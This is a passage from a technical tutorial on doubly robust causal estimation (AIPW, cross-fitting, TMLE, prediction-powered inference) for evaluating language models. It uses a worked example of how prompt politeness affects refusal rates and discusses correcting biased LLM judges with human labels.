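AIPW is an average over prompts, which makes its uncertainty easy to calculate. For one prompt, take the expression inside the sum, with the true nuisance functions, and subtract $\tau$:

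$$\varphi = \mu_1(X) - \mu_0(X) - \tau + \frac{A\,(Y-\mu_1(X))}{e(X)} - \frac{(1-A)(Y-\mu_0(X))}{1-e(X)}.$$

This is the influence function, which averages zero over the population. Divided by $n$, it is roughly the amount by which one prompt moves the estimate. In the log, a refused blunt benign prompt has the value with the largest magnitude, $-0.8/0.25 = -3.2$, because the model rarely refuses such prompts and few benign prompts are blunt. A polite benign prompt that the model answers has a value of only −0.13.

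The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

$$\widehat{\text{se}} = \sqrt{\widehat{\text{Var}}(\varphi)/n},$$

and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the log, with both models correct, the standard error is 0.031 and the interval runs from −0.161 to −0.039. The raw difference has a smaller standard error, 0.029, and its interval of −0.350 to −0.238 excludes the truth.

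Good predictions also narrow the interval. Weighting alone, with known propensities, has a standard error of 0.041 and would need about 70% more prompts to match AIPW. AIPW with the same known propensities and the outcome model that ignores topic has a standard error of 0.036. In this log, a poor outcome model reduces precision somewhat but causes no bias as long as the propensities are right. For large samples, *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* shows that no estimator can improve on the variance of $\varphi$ in the worst case without further assumptions about the data.

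A doubly robust estimate converges to the truth if either model is correct, but its standard confidence interval is generally reliable only if both models approach the truth. For example, with the correct outcome rates, calculated from the log itself, and the constant propensity of 0.55, the estimate is still −0.10 and its true standard error is still 0.031, but the formula gives 0.026. A nominal 95% interval would therefore cover the truth only about 90% of the time. The problem can be worse with flexible models. According to *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning*, if one nuisance function stays wrong, the estimate generally converges more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$, at a rate that depends on how well the other one is fitted.

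### Cross-fitting

With only two topics, the analyst can read the nuisance functions from a table. With real prompts, the analyst needs machine learning to estimate them, and a flexible model can fit the noise in the data as well as the pattern. In the extreme case, an outcome model memorises the log and predicts every recorded outcome exactly. All the residuals are then zero, so AIPW makes no correction.

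Mild overfitting can also bias the effect estimate. In *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) constructed a model that equals the truth plus a small fraction of each observation's noise. The fraction shrinks as the sample grows and could be about 2.5% for 10,000 observations. The model's error falls almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is excellent by the usual measure. Yet when they used the same data to fit the model and estimate the effect, the bias grew without limit relative to the standard error.

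The remedy is to keep each observation out of the models that supply its own predictions. Cross-fitting does this without wasting data:

1. Split the log at random into $K$ parts, often 5 or 10.
2. For each part, fit the propensity and outcome models on the other $K-1$ parts.
3. Use those fitted models to compute the AIPW term for every prompt in the part left out.
4. Average the terms over the whole log, and compute the standard error from their variance.

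Prompts from one conversation or one user are not independent, so they should stay in the same part of the data split. The standard error should treat each user or conversation as one unit.

Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, measured how much the AIPW formula and cross-fitting each contribute. They simulated data modelled on 9,915 American households, in which the true effect of eligibility for a 401(k), a workplace pension plan, on financial assets was about $6,889. They estimated both nuisance functions with random forests, which average many decision trees. Over 10,000 simulated samples, AIPW with cross-fitting had an average bias of $47, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 94.5% of the time. Without cross-fitting, the bias was $142 and the coverage 91.1%. Cross-fitting did little for the simpler methods. Even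 with it, outcome regression had a bias of $595 and coverage of 83%, and weighting had a bias of $756 and coverage of 85%.

The random split adds some noise to the estimate. In a study of hospital admissions and medical spending, Ahrens and colleagues repeated one estimate with five splits and got values from $3,204 to $3,486, a range of about 30% of the standard error. They recommend repeating the procedure several times, reporting the median estimate, and using a standard error that includes the variation between splits. If that variation is large, the fitted models may be unstable or the overlap may be poor.

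### How accurate the nuisance functions must be

The error of a cross-fitted AIPW estimate has three parts: the average of the influence function over the sample, a leftover term from fitting the models, and the product bias. The average shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the standard error measures its typical size. Cross-fitting makes the leftover term negligible if both fitted models approach the truth. The confidence interval is valid only if the product bias is also small compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$.

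Most papers therefore quote the condition that both nuisance errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which makes their product shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$. With 10,000 prompts, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1, so two typical errors of 0.1 could produce a bias of about 0.01, as large as $1/\sqrt{n}$. *On Doubly Robust Inference for Double Machine Learning in Semiparametric Regression* (2021) notes that one model may converge more slowly than $n^{-1/4}$ if the other converges fast enough, a property called rate double robustness. In a randomised experiment the propensity error is zero, so the product is zero however bad the outcome model is.

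For logged text, the condition is demanding. *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* gives the best achievable rate for a function of $d$ covariates with $s$ orders of smoothness (roughly, the number of derivatives it has) as

$$n^{-1/(2 + d/s)},$$

which beats $n^{-1/4}$ only if $s$ is more than half of $d$. With 50 covariates and $s=5$, the rate is $n^{-1/12}$. For a million prompts that is 0.32, where $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.03. Language models often represent a text as a list of several hundred numbers, and no realistic amount of smoothness could make up for that many. The nuisance functions must have some simpler structure, for example by depending on only a few of those numbers, and the fitting method must be able to find it.

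Ahrens and colleagues warn that many of the theoretical guarantees do not apply to machine-learning software with its default settings. The choice of method can change the answer. For one group of patients in the hospital study, simple parametric models gave an effect of $2,534 and random forests gave $937, each with a standard error of about $430. Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed a study of an online labour market that controlled for the text of job postings, and found that reasonable learning methods led to qualitatively different conclusions. Cross-fitting provides a partial check because it already produces predictions for data the models have not seen. An analyst can use these to see which model predicts tone or refusals better, but outperforming other models doesn't prove that a model's error is below $n^{-1/4}$.

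### Targeted maximum likelihood

AIPW can return impossible values. Suppose a log of 50 prompts includes one polite prompt that the model refused, with a propensity of 0.01 and a predicted refusal probability of 0.02. The correction for that prompt alone adds $(0.98/0.01)/50 = 1.96$ to the estimated refusal rate, but a true refusal rate cannot exceed 1.

*Targeted Maximum Likelihood Learning* (van der Laan and Rubin, 2006) introduced targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE), which avoids this by changing the outcome model's predictions before averaging them, so the result is always an average of probabilities. The steps below apply TMLE to the politeness log with an outcome model that ignores topic. They follow *Performance of Cross-Validated Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Smith, Phillips and colleagues, 2024).

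1. **Initial fit.** Fit the outcome model. Here it predicts 0.173 for every polite prompt and 0.467 for every blunt one. Fit the propensity model as well, which here gives the correct values of 0.25 and 0.75.

2. **Clever covariate.** For each prompt, compute $H_1 = 1/\hat e(X)$ if it is polite or $H_0 = 1/(1-\hat e(X))$ if it is blunt. A polite sensitive prompt has $H_1 = 4$ and a polite benign one has $H_1 = 4/3$.

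3. **Fluctuation.** Shift the predictions on the log-odds scale, by an amount proportional to the clever covariate:
$$\text{logit}\,\hat\mu_a^*(X) = \text{logit}\,\hat\mu_a(X) + \delta_a H_a(X), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$
A logistic regression of the outcomes on the clever covariates, with the initial predictions held fixed as a starting point, estimates $\delta_1$ and $\delta_0$. In the log they are about 0.21 and −0.15.

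4. **Plug-in.** Compute the new predictions for every prompt under both tones and average the differences. The polite predictions are now 0.33 for sensitive prompts and 0.22 for benign ones, which average to $0.4 \times 0.33 + 0.6 \times 0.22 \approx 0.26$. The blunt predictions are 0.42 and 0.32, which average to 0.36. The effect is −0.10.

The regression in step 3 chooses $\delta_1$ by maximum likelihood, which makes the weighted residuals of the polite prompts, $\sum_i A_i H_1(X_i)\,(Y_i - \hat\mu_1^*(X_i))$, add up to zero. That sum is AIPW's correction term. TMLE therefore needs no correction at the end, because its predictions already include it. TMLE's standard error comes from the same influence function as AIPW's.

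Targeting corrects only the average over the log. The targeted predictions for each topic are still wrong, since the true refusal rates for polite prompts are 0.50 and 0.10, so 0.33 is not a valid estimate of the refusal rate for polite sensitive prompts.

Adding an inverse propensity to the outcome regression is older than TMLE, and Bang and Robins credit the idea to Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins. Published versions differ in sign. *Combining Doubly Robust Methods and Machine Learning for Estimating Average Treatment Effects* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) puts a minus sign in front of $H_0$, which only reverses the sign of $\delta_0$.

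TMLE is as vulnerable to overfitting as AIPW, because an initial model that has memorised the data leaves no residuals for the fluctuation step to use. In simulated samples of 200 and 1,000 people, Smith and colleagues compared standard TMLE with a version that cross-validates the outcome model. When random forests were among the learning methods, the standard version's intervals contained the true value too rarely. Cross-validation improved coverage without changing the bias, but coverage was still too low in some settings where 80% of the sample was treated.

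### The partially linear form

Chernozhukov and colleagues introduced debiased machine learning with a model in which the treatment has one constant effect, $\theta$, and the covariates can act in any way:

$$Y = \theta A + g(X) + U, \qquad A = e(X) + V.$$

Here $U$ and $V$ are noise that the covariates do not predict. The analyst predicts the treatment from the covariates and keeps the residual $\hat V = A - \hat e(X)$, which is the variation in tone that topic does not explain. The estimate compares this residual with the part of the outcome that $g$ does not explain:

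$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \hat V_i\,\big(Y_i - \hat g(X_i)\big)}{\sum_i \hat V_i A_i}.$$

The doubly robust estimator's bias depends on the product of the errors in $\hat e$ and $\hat g$. In the politeness log, the estimate is −0.10 if either function is correct and −0.294 if both ignore topic.

A more common version predicts the outcome from the covariates alone, with $\ell(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, and regresses one residual on the other:

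$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \hat V_i\,\big(Y_i - \hat\ell(X_i)\big)}{\sum_i \hat V_i^2}.$$

This estimator is easier to fit because estimating $\ell$ is an ordinary prediction problem, unlike estimating $g$. It is also insensitive to small errors in both functions. But it is not doubly robust, because its bias includes the square of the propensity error as well as the product of the two functions' errors. With the correct $\ell$ and a constant propensity of 0.55, it converges to −0.076 in the politeness log.

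Both versions assume that the effect is the same for every prompt. If it varies, the estimates converge to a weighted average, with weights proportional to $e(X)(1-e(X))$, so topics where both tones are common count the most. Suppose politeness lowers refusals by 0.20 on sensitive prompts and has no effect on benign ones, and that half of the sensitive prompts but only 5% of the benign ones are polite. If the average effect over the log is −0.08, the partially linear estimate converges to −0.16. This weighted average may still be useful, but it is a different quantity from the estimand.

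### Choosing an estimator

Cross-fitted AIPW is a sensible default for estimating the average effect of a binary treatment. Analysts can use known propensities directly in the formula and see how much each prompt contributes to the result. It is a form of debiased machine learning, which includes any method that combines a Neyman-orthogonal formula with cross-fitting.

TMLE has the advantage over AIPW when the outcome is bounded and the estimate may fall near a bound, as with rare refusals. The two are equivalent in large samples, so any gain comes in small or difficult samples. Tan and colleagues found that TMLE combined with machine learning performed best overall in simulations motivated by studies of drug safety. In *From Structural Equation Modeling to Targeted Learning*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that TMLE performed about as well as a conventional parametric model when that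 model was correct, and had less bias and better coverage when the model was wrong. TMLE keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, but this does not make it accurate. In the example with 50 prompts, the estimate would still depend heavily on one refusal.

The partially linear form suits treatments measured on a scale, such as a politeness score from 1 to 5, when a single slope is an acceptable summary of the effect. It never divides by an individual propensity, so a few prompts with extreme propensities distort the estimate less. However, the analyst must either assume a constant effect or accept an average with unusual weights.

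### What double robustness does not protect against

All these methods rely on the same identifying assumptions, and double robustness does not relax any of them. Ahrens and colleagues write that debiased machine learning is useful only once the analyst has defined the target and understands the assumptions that connect it to the data.

Double robustness does not protect against unmeasured confounding. Suppose topic is a confounder but the log never recorded it. The correct nuisance functions given the recorded covariates are then a constant propensity of 0.55 and refusal rates of 0.173 and 0.467. Both models are correct and the product bias is zero, but AIPW still converges to −0.294, the confounded difference between the refusal rates. In the theorem, "correct" means correct given the recorded covariates, which may omit a confounder.

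Without overlap, even a correct propensity model cannot correct errors in the outcome model. If nobody ever wrote a polite sensitive prompt, the true propensity for politeness among sensitive prompts is zero, and there are no residuals to correct the outcome model's guess for polite ones. Suppose the model assumes that polite sensitive prompts have the same refusal rate as polite benign ones, 0.10, when the true rate is 0.50. The estimated refusal rate for all polite prompts is then 0.10 instead of the true 0.26, and the estimated effect is −0.26 instead of the true −0.10. If the true propensity is very small but not zero, the correction depends on a few prompts with large weights, so its variance is high.

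The theorem also takes $Y(1)$ as given, so it offers no help if "polite" covers wordings with different effects.

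## Randomised tests with few human labels

In the politeness log, the analyst had to estimate both nuisance functions. A new experiment can remove the need to estimate one of them. For example, an analyst could sample prompts, run the model on a polite and a blunt version of each, have a judge score every response, and ask people to label a random subset.

The missing data are now the labels. Every response has a label $Y$ that a person would give it, but the analyst sees $Y$ only for the responses people read. Being read serves as the treatment, the judge's score $J$ as the outcome model, and the labelling probability as the propensity. The analyst sets this probability and therefore knows it exactly.

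### Correcting a biased judge

Let $L_i = 1$ if a person labels response $i$, and let $e$ be the labelling probability. For one version of the prompts, the AIPW estimate of the average human label is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[J_i + \frac{L_i}{e}\,(Y_i - J_i)\right].$$

If people label $n$ of the $N$ responses, chosen at random, then $e = n/N$ and the formula simplifies to

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,L_i=1}(Y_i - J_i),$$

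the judge's average over all responses plus the average residual on the labelled ones. Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors introduced almost the same estimator in *Science* in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, or PPI. Their version averages the judge's scores over the unlabelled responses only. van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that this is AIPW with every judge score multiplied by $N/(N-n)$, so PPI is a special case of a method from 1994.

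In an invented example, a test produces 5,000 responses to polite prompts, and people label 500 of them. The judge wrongly counts many partial answers as refusals and flags 1,550 of the 5,000. The 500 labelled responses divide as follows.

| | People: refusal | People: not a refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: refusal | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Judge: not a refusal | 10 | 340 | 350 |

The raw judge mean is 0.31, with a standard error of 0.007. Among the labelled responses, the judge's refusal rate is 0.30 and the human rate is 0.20, so the average residual is −0.10 and the corrected mean is 0.21. Its standard error comes from

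$$\widehat{\text{se}}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{n}{N}\,\text{Var}(Y) + \Big(1-\frac{n}{N}\Big)\text{Var}(Y-J)\right] = \frac{0.1 \times 0.16 + 0.9 \times 0.13}{500},$$

which gives 0.016 and a 95% interval of 0.178 to 0.242. The raw judge's interval, 0.297 to 0.323, is much narrower and lies entirely above it. The human labels alone give 0.20 with a standard error of 0.018, so this judge has helped a little.

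The correction works no matter how bad the judge is, because the analyst knows the labelling probability. For a yes-or-no judge, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that PPI is unbiased at every sample size. If a coin flip replaced the judge in the example, the estimate would still be right on average, but its standard error would rise to 0.028, and the analyst would do better to use the labels alone.

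The effect of politeness is the difference between the two versions' corrected means. The correction is needed because the judge's bias cancels only if it is the same for both versions. For example, a judge may misread softly worded answers, and polite prompts may well produce more of them. Arawjo's simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) showed that tests on raw judge scores often detect effects that do not exist, even when the judge agrees closely with people. For scores on a rating scale, false positives were most common when the standard agreement statistics were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect agreement. A likely reason is that when a judge has little random error, even a small systematic bias becomes statistically significant.

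### When people do not label at random

Suppose people save effort by checking only the responses that the judge flagged. In the example, they would find that 60 of the 150 flags are wrong, so the average residual is −0.4. Adding this to the judge's mean gives an impossible refusal rate of −0.09. Unflagged responses had no chance of being labelled, which is a failure of overlap, and weighting can't repair the estimate because nobody sees the refusals that the judge missed.

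Other departures are harder to notice. Raters may skip upsetting responses, so the labels under-represent prompts where refusals are common. An analyst may also use the labelled responses to find the judge's mistakes and improve its instructions. The judge then fits those responses better than the rest, so the residuals understate its error. Arawjo compares this to p-hacking and advises tuning the judge on a separate set of labels.

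Very small samples can give unreliable estimates even when the responses to label are chosen at random. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition and reports no statistics below 15. Thirty is far too few when refusals are rare. If the model refuses 2.5% of prompts, 30 random labels have a 47% chance of including no refusals. The judge and the raters may then agree on every labelled response, which makes all the residuals zero, as if the judge were perfect. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements to each condition, one in each direction, and disclosing them.

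### Tuning, recalibration and unequal labelling

A later version of the method, PPI++, multiplies the judge's scores by a number $\lambda$ that controls how much the estimate relies on them:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar J_{\text{all}} - \bar J_{\text{labelled}}\big).$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the formula uses only the human labels, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the AIPW estimate above. The variance is smallest at $\lambda = \text{Cov}(Y,J)/\text{Var}(J)$, which is 0.57 in the example. The estimate becomes $0.20 + 0.57 \times (0.31 - 0.30) = 0.206$, and the standard error falls from 0.016 to 0.014. If the judge's scores are uncorrelated with the human labels, the best $\lambda$ is zero, so in large samples tuning never does worse than using the human labels alone.

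Recalibration gives the same estimate. People confirmed 60% of the judge's flags and found refusals in about 3% of the unflagged responses. Replacing the judge's "yes" with 0.60 and its "no" with 0.03, then averaging over all 5,000 responses, gives 0.206. van der Laan and van der Laan prove that a straight-line recalibration is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples. When the judge gives graded scores, they also recommend isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls. In large samples it has the lowest variance of any such curve. Fitting the curve to the same labels that supply the correction introduces a small bias, which cross-fitting removes.

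Few labels make both steps risky. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, tested whether three models answered election questions differently when the prompt stated the user's race or party. They made 72 comparisons, and in each, five people rated each of 40 pairs of responses. In a trial run with GPT-5-mini in place of the human raters, where the right answers were known, choosing $\lambda$ from so few labels made the intervals too narrow. They therefore fixed $\lambda$ at 1 for the human data and learned the recalibration curve for each comparison from the other 71. This narrowed the intervals, and each comparison still used its own labels for the correction. They also prove that a straight line learned from other comparisons adds nothing to PPI++, so the approach helps only if the relation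 between judge and human scores is curved.

The analyst can also make some responses more likely to be labelled than others. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) gives each response its own labelling probability $e(X_i)$ and divides the response's residual by that probability. The best rule makes $e(x)$ proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on responses like $x$, up to a maximum of 1. In the example, after recalibration, the rule has people read about 18% of the flagged responses and 6% of the unflagged ones. With the same 500 labels, this lowers the standard error by about another 12%. In practice the analyst has to guess where the judge errs. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as every response has some chance of a label and the analyst records the probabilities actually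 used.

By their formula for a single labelling rate, recalibrating the judge in the example reduces the share of responses that people should label from 26% to 12%, if a human label costs 100 times as much as a judge's score. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for computing how often to use each judge, alone or with others, when several are available at different prices. With small budgets, the method relies mainly on the cheap judges.

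### How many labels a judge saves

The saving depends on the squared correlation $r^2$ between the judge's scores and the human labels. With tuning, $n$ human labels are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - r^2\,(1 - n/N)}$$

labels without a judge. In the example $r^2$ is 0.43, so the 500 labels do the work of 814.

Arawjo checked this formula in simulations with 1,000 judged items and several kinds of score and statistical test. At $r^2 = 0.4$, adding the judge made the human labels as useful as about 1.5 times as many labels alone, and at 0.6, about 2.3 times as many. Below 0.2, the gain was too small to justify using a judge.

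Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on human scores from six machine translation datasets, each with 11 to 17 systems and more than 1,000 texts. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 texts with human scores and 800 without, and compared the results with the averages of all the human scores. Intervals computed from one language-model judge's scores alone contained the true difference between two systems about 30% of the time, instead of 95%. The corrected intervals came close to 95% and were narrower than those from the human scores alone. When the unlabelled texts far outnumber the labelled ones, the share of labels saved is approximately $r^2$, where $r$ is here the correlation between the judge's and the humans' *differences* in scores for the two systems. A judge that easily separates good translations from bad ones may therefore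 still save few labels when two systems are nearly equal.

They also found that both systems should translate the same texts. Using separate texts raised the variance of the corrected estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. For a politeness test, this means people should label both responses in a pair.

The largest efficiency gains come from questions with a definite answer. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) estimates accuracy within subgroups, such as one difficulty level of a mathematics test. It combines several signals, including judge scores, the model's stated confidence and comparisons with other models, instead of relying on one judge. This raised efficiency by a factor of 2.73 to 11.03 across eight benchmarks. By the paper's formula, an elevenfold gain requires signals that explain more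 than 90% of the variation in correctness within a subgroup.

Judges of open-ended quality fall far short of that. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68.34% of comparisons. If both options win equally often, this corresponds to an $r^2$ of about 0.13. Even with unlimited judging, each human label would then be worth at most 1.16 human labels used without a judge.

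Using a judge that is no more accurate than the model it judges also limits the savings, and this is usually the situation when testing the newest model. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt state the limit in the subtitle of a 2025 paper, "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data". Suppose, for example, that the model and the judge each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, with no errors in common, and that the judge marks an answer wrong whenever it would have answered differently. It marks 20% of the answers wrong, and half of those marks are mistakes. Then $r^2$ is 0.44 and the labels are worth at most 1.8 times their number. As both error rates fall, this factor approaches 2 without reaching it. If the two sometimes make the same mistake, the judge misses it and the factor is lower. Bigger savings need a judge that is better than the model or has something the model lacked, such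 as a reference answer.

### Raters who drop out or differ from the users

So far the analyst has controlled who labels what. Often the available raters differ from the people whose opinion matters, and some of them quit. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) correct for both problems in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their method allows the mix of raters and conversations to differ between the labelled data and the target population, and the chance that a rater finishes to depend on the rater's recorded traits and the content. The labelling probability is now unknown, so the method needs both nuisance functions again.

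The first, $\hat\mu$, predicts a human rating from the rater's traits, the content and a persona rating. A persona rating is the score that a judge gives when its prompt tells it to answer as a person of a certain age, race or other background. The second is a weight,

$$\alpha = C\,\frac{\omega(W)}{\pi(W)},$$

where $W$ is the combination of rater and content, $C$ is 1 if the rater finished and 0 otherwise, $\omega(W)$ is how much more common that combination is in the target population than in the labelled data, and $\pi(W)$ is the probability of finishing. The estimate is the average of $\hat\mu$ over the target population plus the average weighted residual over the labelled data. This is the AIPW formula with a more complicated propensity. The persona ratings are only an input to $\hat\mu$, so they can be badly biased without invalidating the result.

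Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. The first was fully synthetic. The second used 1,000 conversations from PRISM, a collection of chats with language models, with GPT-5 ratings in place of human ones. The third was the only one with human ratings, and used 300 conversations from the safety dataset DICES with 25 ratings each. In most tests, they made the persona ratings by adding controlled errors to the true ones. They varied the persona quality, the population difference and the drop-out rate, with 40 trials per setting. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true mean, averaged over the settings.

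| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the available ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| PPI with recalibration | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, $\omega$ and $\pi$ fitted separately | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, $\omega/\pi$ fitted directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

PPI++ fails almost completely because it assumes that the labelled data are a random sample of the target. The last two rows use the same doubly robust formula and differ only in how they estimate the weights. Dividing one fitted model by another is unstable when the covariates describe text, and fitting the ratio in a single step works much better. However, the single-step method gives wider intervals, 0.09 points on the four-point DICES scale compared with 0.05 for recalibrated PPI.

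Double robustness does not protect against bias when both nuisance functions are wrong. Suppose the rating model is 0.5 points too high for half of the target population, and the weights for that half are 20% too small. The correction removes 80% of the error and leaves a bias of $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ points, which is more than half the width of the average DICES interval. Coverage of 86% on DICES suggests that errors of this kind remained even in the best version. Better persona ratings help. Coverage on PRISM and DICES was satisfactory once the correlation between persona ratings and true ratings reached about 0.65, but GPT-5, as a real persona judge on DICES, reached only 0.43.

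The method also assumes that raters with the same recorded traits would give the same content the same average rating in both populations. If paid raters are more tolerant than users of the same age, race and education, the estimate will be wrong even if both nuisance functions are perfect. This error can't be detected without labels from the target population.

### Missing cells in evaluation tables

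The same logic applies to a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each prompt, with some combinations never run. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) fills the gaps with matrix completion, which predicts a missing score from patterns in the rest of the table. For instance, a new model may resemble one older model on mathematics and another on creative writing, and a few observed scores are enough to detect this. These predictions replace the judge. To correct them, the method holds out some of the new model's observed scores, predicts those scores from the rest, and adds the average residual to the average prediction.

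Skipping a cell saves generating the response as well as scoring it. On five benchmarks, with tasks from translation to software repair, the method needed about 45% of the scores to match the precision of an ordinary average over 60% of them. Its 90% intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time. Filling in the missing scores without the correction did not give valid intervals.

This works only if the analyst chooses which cells to observe without regard to the prompts. Published tables rarely meet this condition. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) compiled a table of scores by model and benchmark and found only 23.3% of the cells filled, with popular models and benchmarks over-represented. Many scores come from the companies that sell the models. If a company publishes only its good results, whether a cell is empty depends on the missing score itself, and weighting by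 popularity does not correct for that.

Public leaderboards built from votes have a milder version of the problem. On Arena, users compare two anonymous responses, and well-known models appear in far more comparisons than new or weak ones. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, use the votes to estimate a table of each model's hidden ability on each type of task. They weight comparisons by the inverse of their sampling probability and then correct the fitted table's bias. Some platforms also choose the next pair of models based on earlier votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to rankings from such data, since most earlier methods assume that votes do not influence which pairs are compared next.

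### What the interval covers

If responses are chosen for human labelling at random with known probabilities, and enough are labelled, the analyst gets a valid interval for the average label these raters would give this model's responses to prompts sampled in the same way. The target is the human label, so if the raters count partial answers as refusals, the corrected estimate will too, however many labels they supply. For two randomised versions of each prompt, the difference between the corrected means estimates the causal effect of the rewriting procedure on that average label. Applying the result to prompts sampled differently, or reusing the correction for another model, requires assumptions that random labelling does not guarantee.

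## When a language model writes the treatments

An analyst who picks responses for human labelling sets the labelling probabilities, and so knows them. Similarly, when a language model writes the texts under study, the sampling software sets the probability of every token and can often record it. These probabilities are valid propensities for single tokens. But most causal questions concern an attribute of a whole text, such as urgency, whose propensity the analyst usually has to estimate.

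### Sampling as randomisation

*Heads or Tails* (2025) treats a language model and its sampling software as a deterministic function whose inputs are the prompt and a fresh random number between 0 and 1 for each token. The same prompt and random numbers always produce the same text.

The random number is unrelated to the reader, the topic or anything else that might affect the outcome. Let $S$ be the full text before some position, $V$ the token drawn there, and $Y(v)$ the outcome if that token were $v$ and sampling then continued as usual. Then

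$$\{Y(v)\} \perp V \mid S, \qquad P(V=v \mid S) = p(v \mid S).$$

Ignorability holds by construction because the software samples the text at random, and the propensity is the probability it used to sample. For example, if a model opens some of its requests with "Please", an analyst can estimate how that opening affects refusals without fitting a propensity model, by weighting each request by the inverse of the recorded probability of its opening. The estimate includes the effect of everything that "Please" makes more likely later in the request.

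Discarding texts after generation breaks this guarantee. Feldman and colleagues sensibly removed texts that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged incoherent. Some openings lead to incoherent texts more often than others, so the recorded probabilities no longer describe the remaining texts.

### Zero, extreme and misreported probabilities

Random sampling does not guarantee overlap, because many systems truncate the distribution before drawing a token. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines the common rules: top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The next table applies these rules, and a low temperature, to an invented model that can open a request with one of four words.

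| Opening word | Model's probability | Top-k, $k=2$ | Top-p, $p=0.9$ | Temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 0.60 | 0.706 | 0.632 | 0.970 |
| I | 0.25 | 0.294 | 0.263 | 0.029 |
| Please | 0.10 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.0007 |
| Urgent | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.00005 |

Under top-p, no request opens with "Urgent", so the data contain nothing about that opening. At temperature 0.25, about one request in 1,300 opens with "Please", and each one gets a weight of about 1,300. Truncation can be severe in practice. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) found that top-p allowed only "is" after "My name" and only "Trump" after "Donald". An analyst who controls the generation can avoid both problems by setting the temperature to 1 and turning truncation off, as *Stale but Stable* (2026) did in its training experiments.

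The recorded probabilities may also differ from the ones used for sampling. By default, vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, reports probabilities computed before it applies temperature, truncation or repetition penalties. In the example at temperature 0.25, it would report 0.10 for "Please" when the true probability was 0.0007, and the analyst would use a weight of 10 instead of 1,300. Another setting returns the final probabilities. An earlier version of the sampler reported adjusted probabilities by default, so an analyst with old logs needs to know which version produced them.

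### From tokens to attributes

Let $w(s)$ be 1 if text $s$ is urgent and 0 if it is not, and let $z(s)$ be its other relevant features. The propensity of urgency given those features is

$$e(z) = \frac{\sum_{s:\,w(s)=1,\,z(s)=z} \pi(s)}{\sum_{s:\,z(s)=z} \pi(s)},$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the probability that the writer produces $s$. Token probabilities give $\pi(s)$ for one text at a time, but the sums run over every possible text with those features. The analyst can't compute them and has to generate many texts, code their features and estimate the propensity from this sample.

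There is a shortcut, but it answers a different question. If a coin flip decided between an urgent and a neutral instruction, the analyst can compute the probability of a finished text under each. Bayes' rule then gives the exact probability that the text came from the urgent instruction:

$$P(\text{urgent instruction} \mid s) = \frac{\pi_1(s)}{\pi_1(s) + \pi_0(s)}.$$

This conditions on the whole text, including its urgency, so the result is usually close to 0 or 1. For example, if a text has 100 tokens and each is 5% more likely under the urgent instruction, the result is 0.992.

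Knowing the probability that a reader receives a particular text is not enough to isolate the effect of one feature of the text, such as urgency. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) describes a design in which each reader gets one of $n$ texts at random, so every text has probability $1/n$. This removes confounding from outside the text, such as readers choosing what interests them, but urgency can still be correlated with other features of the text that affect the reader.

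### Urgent requests and deadlines

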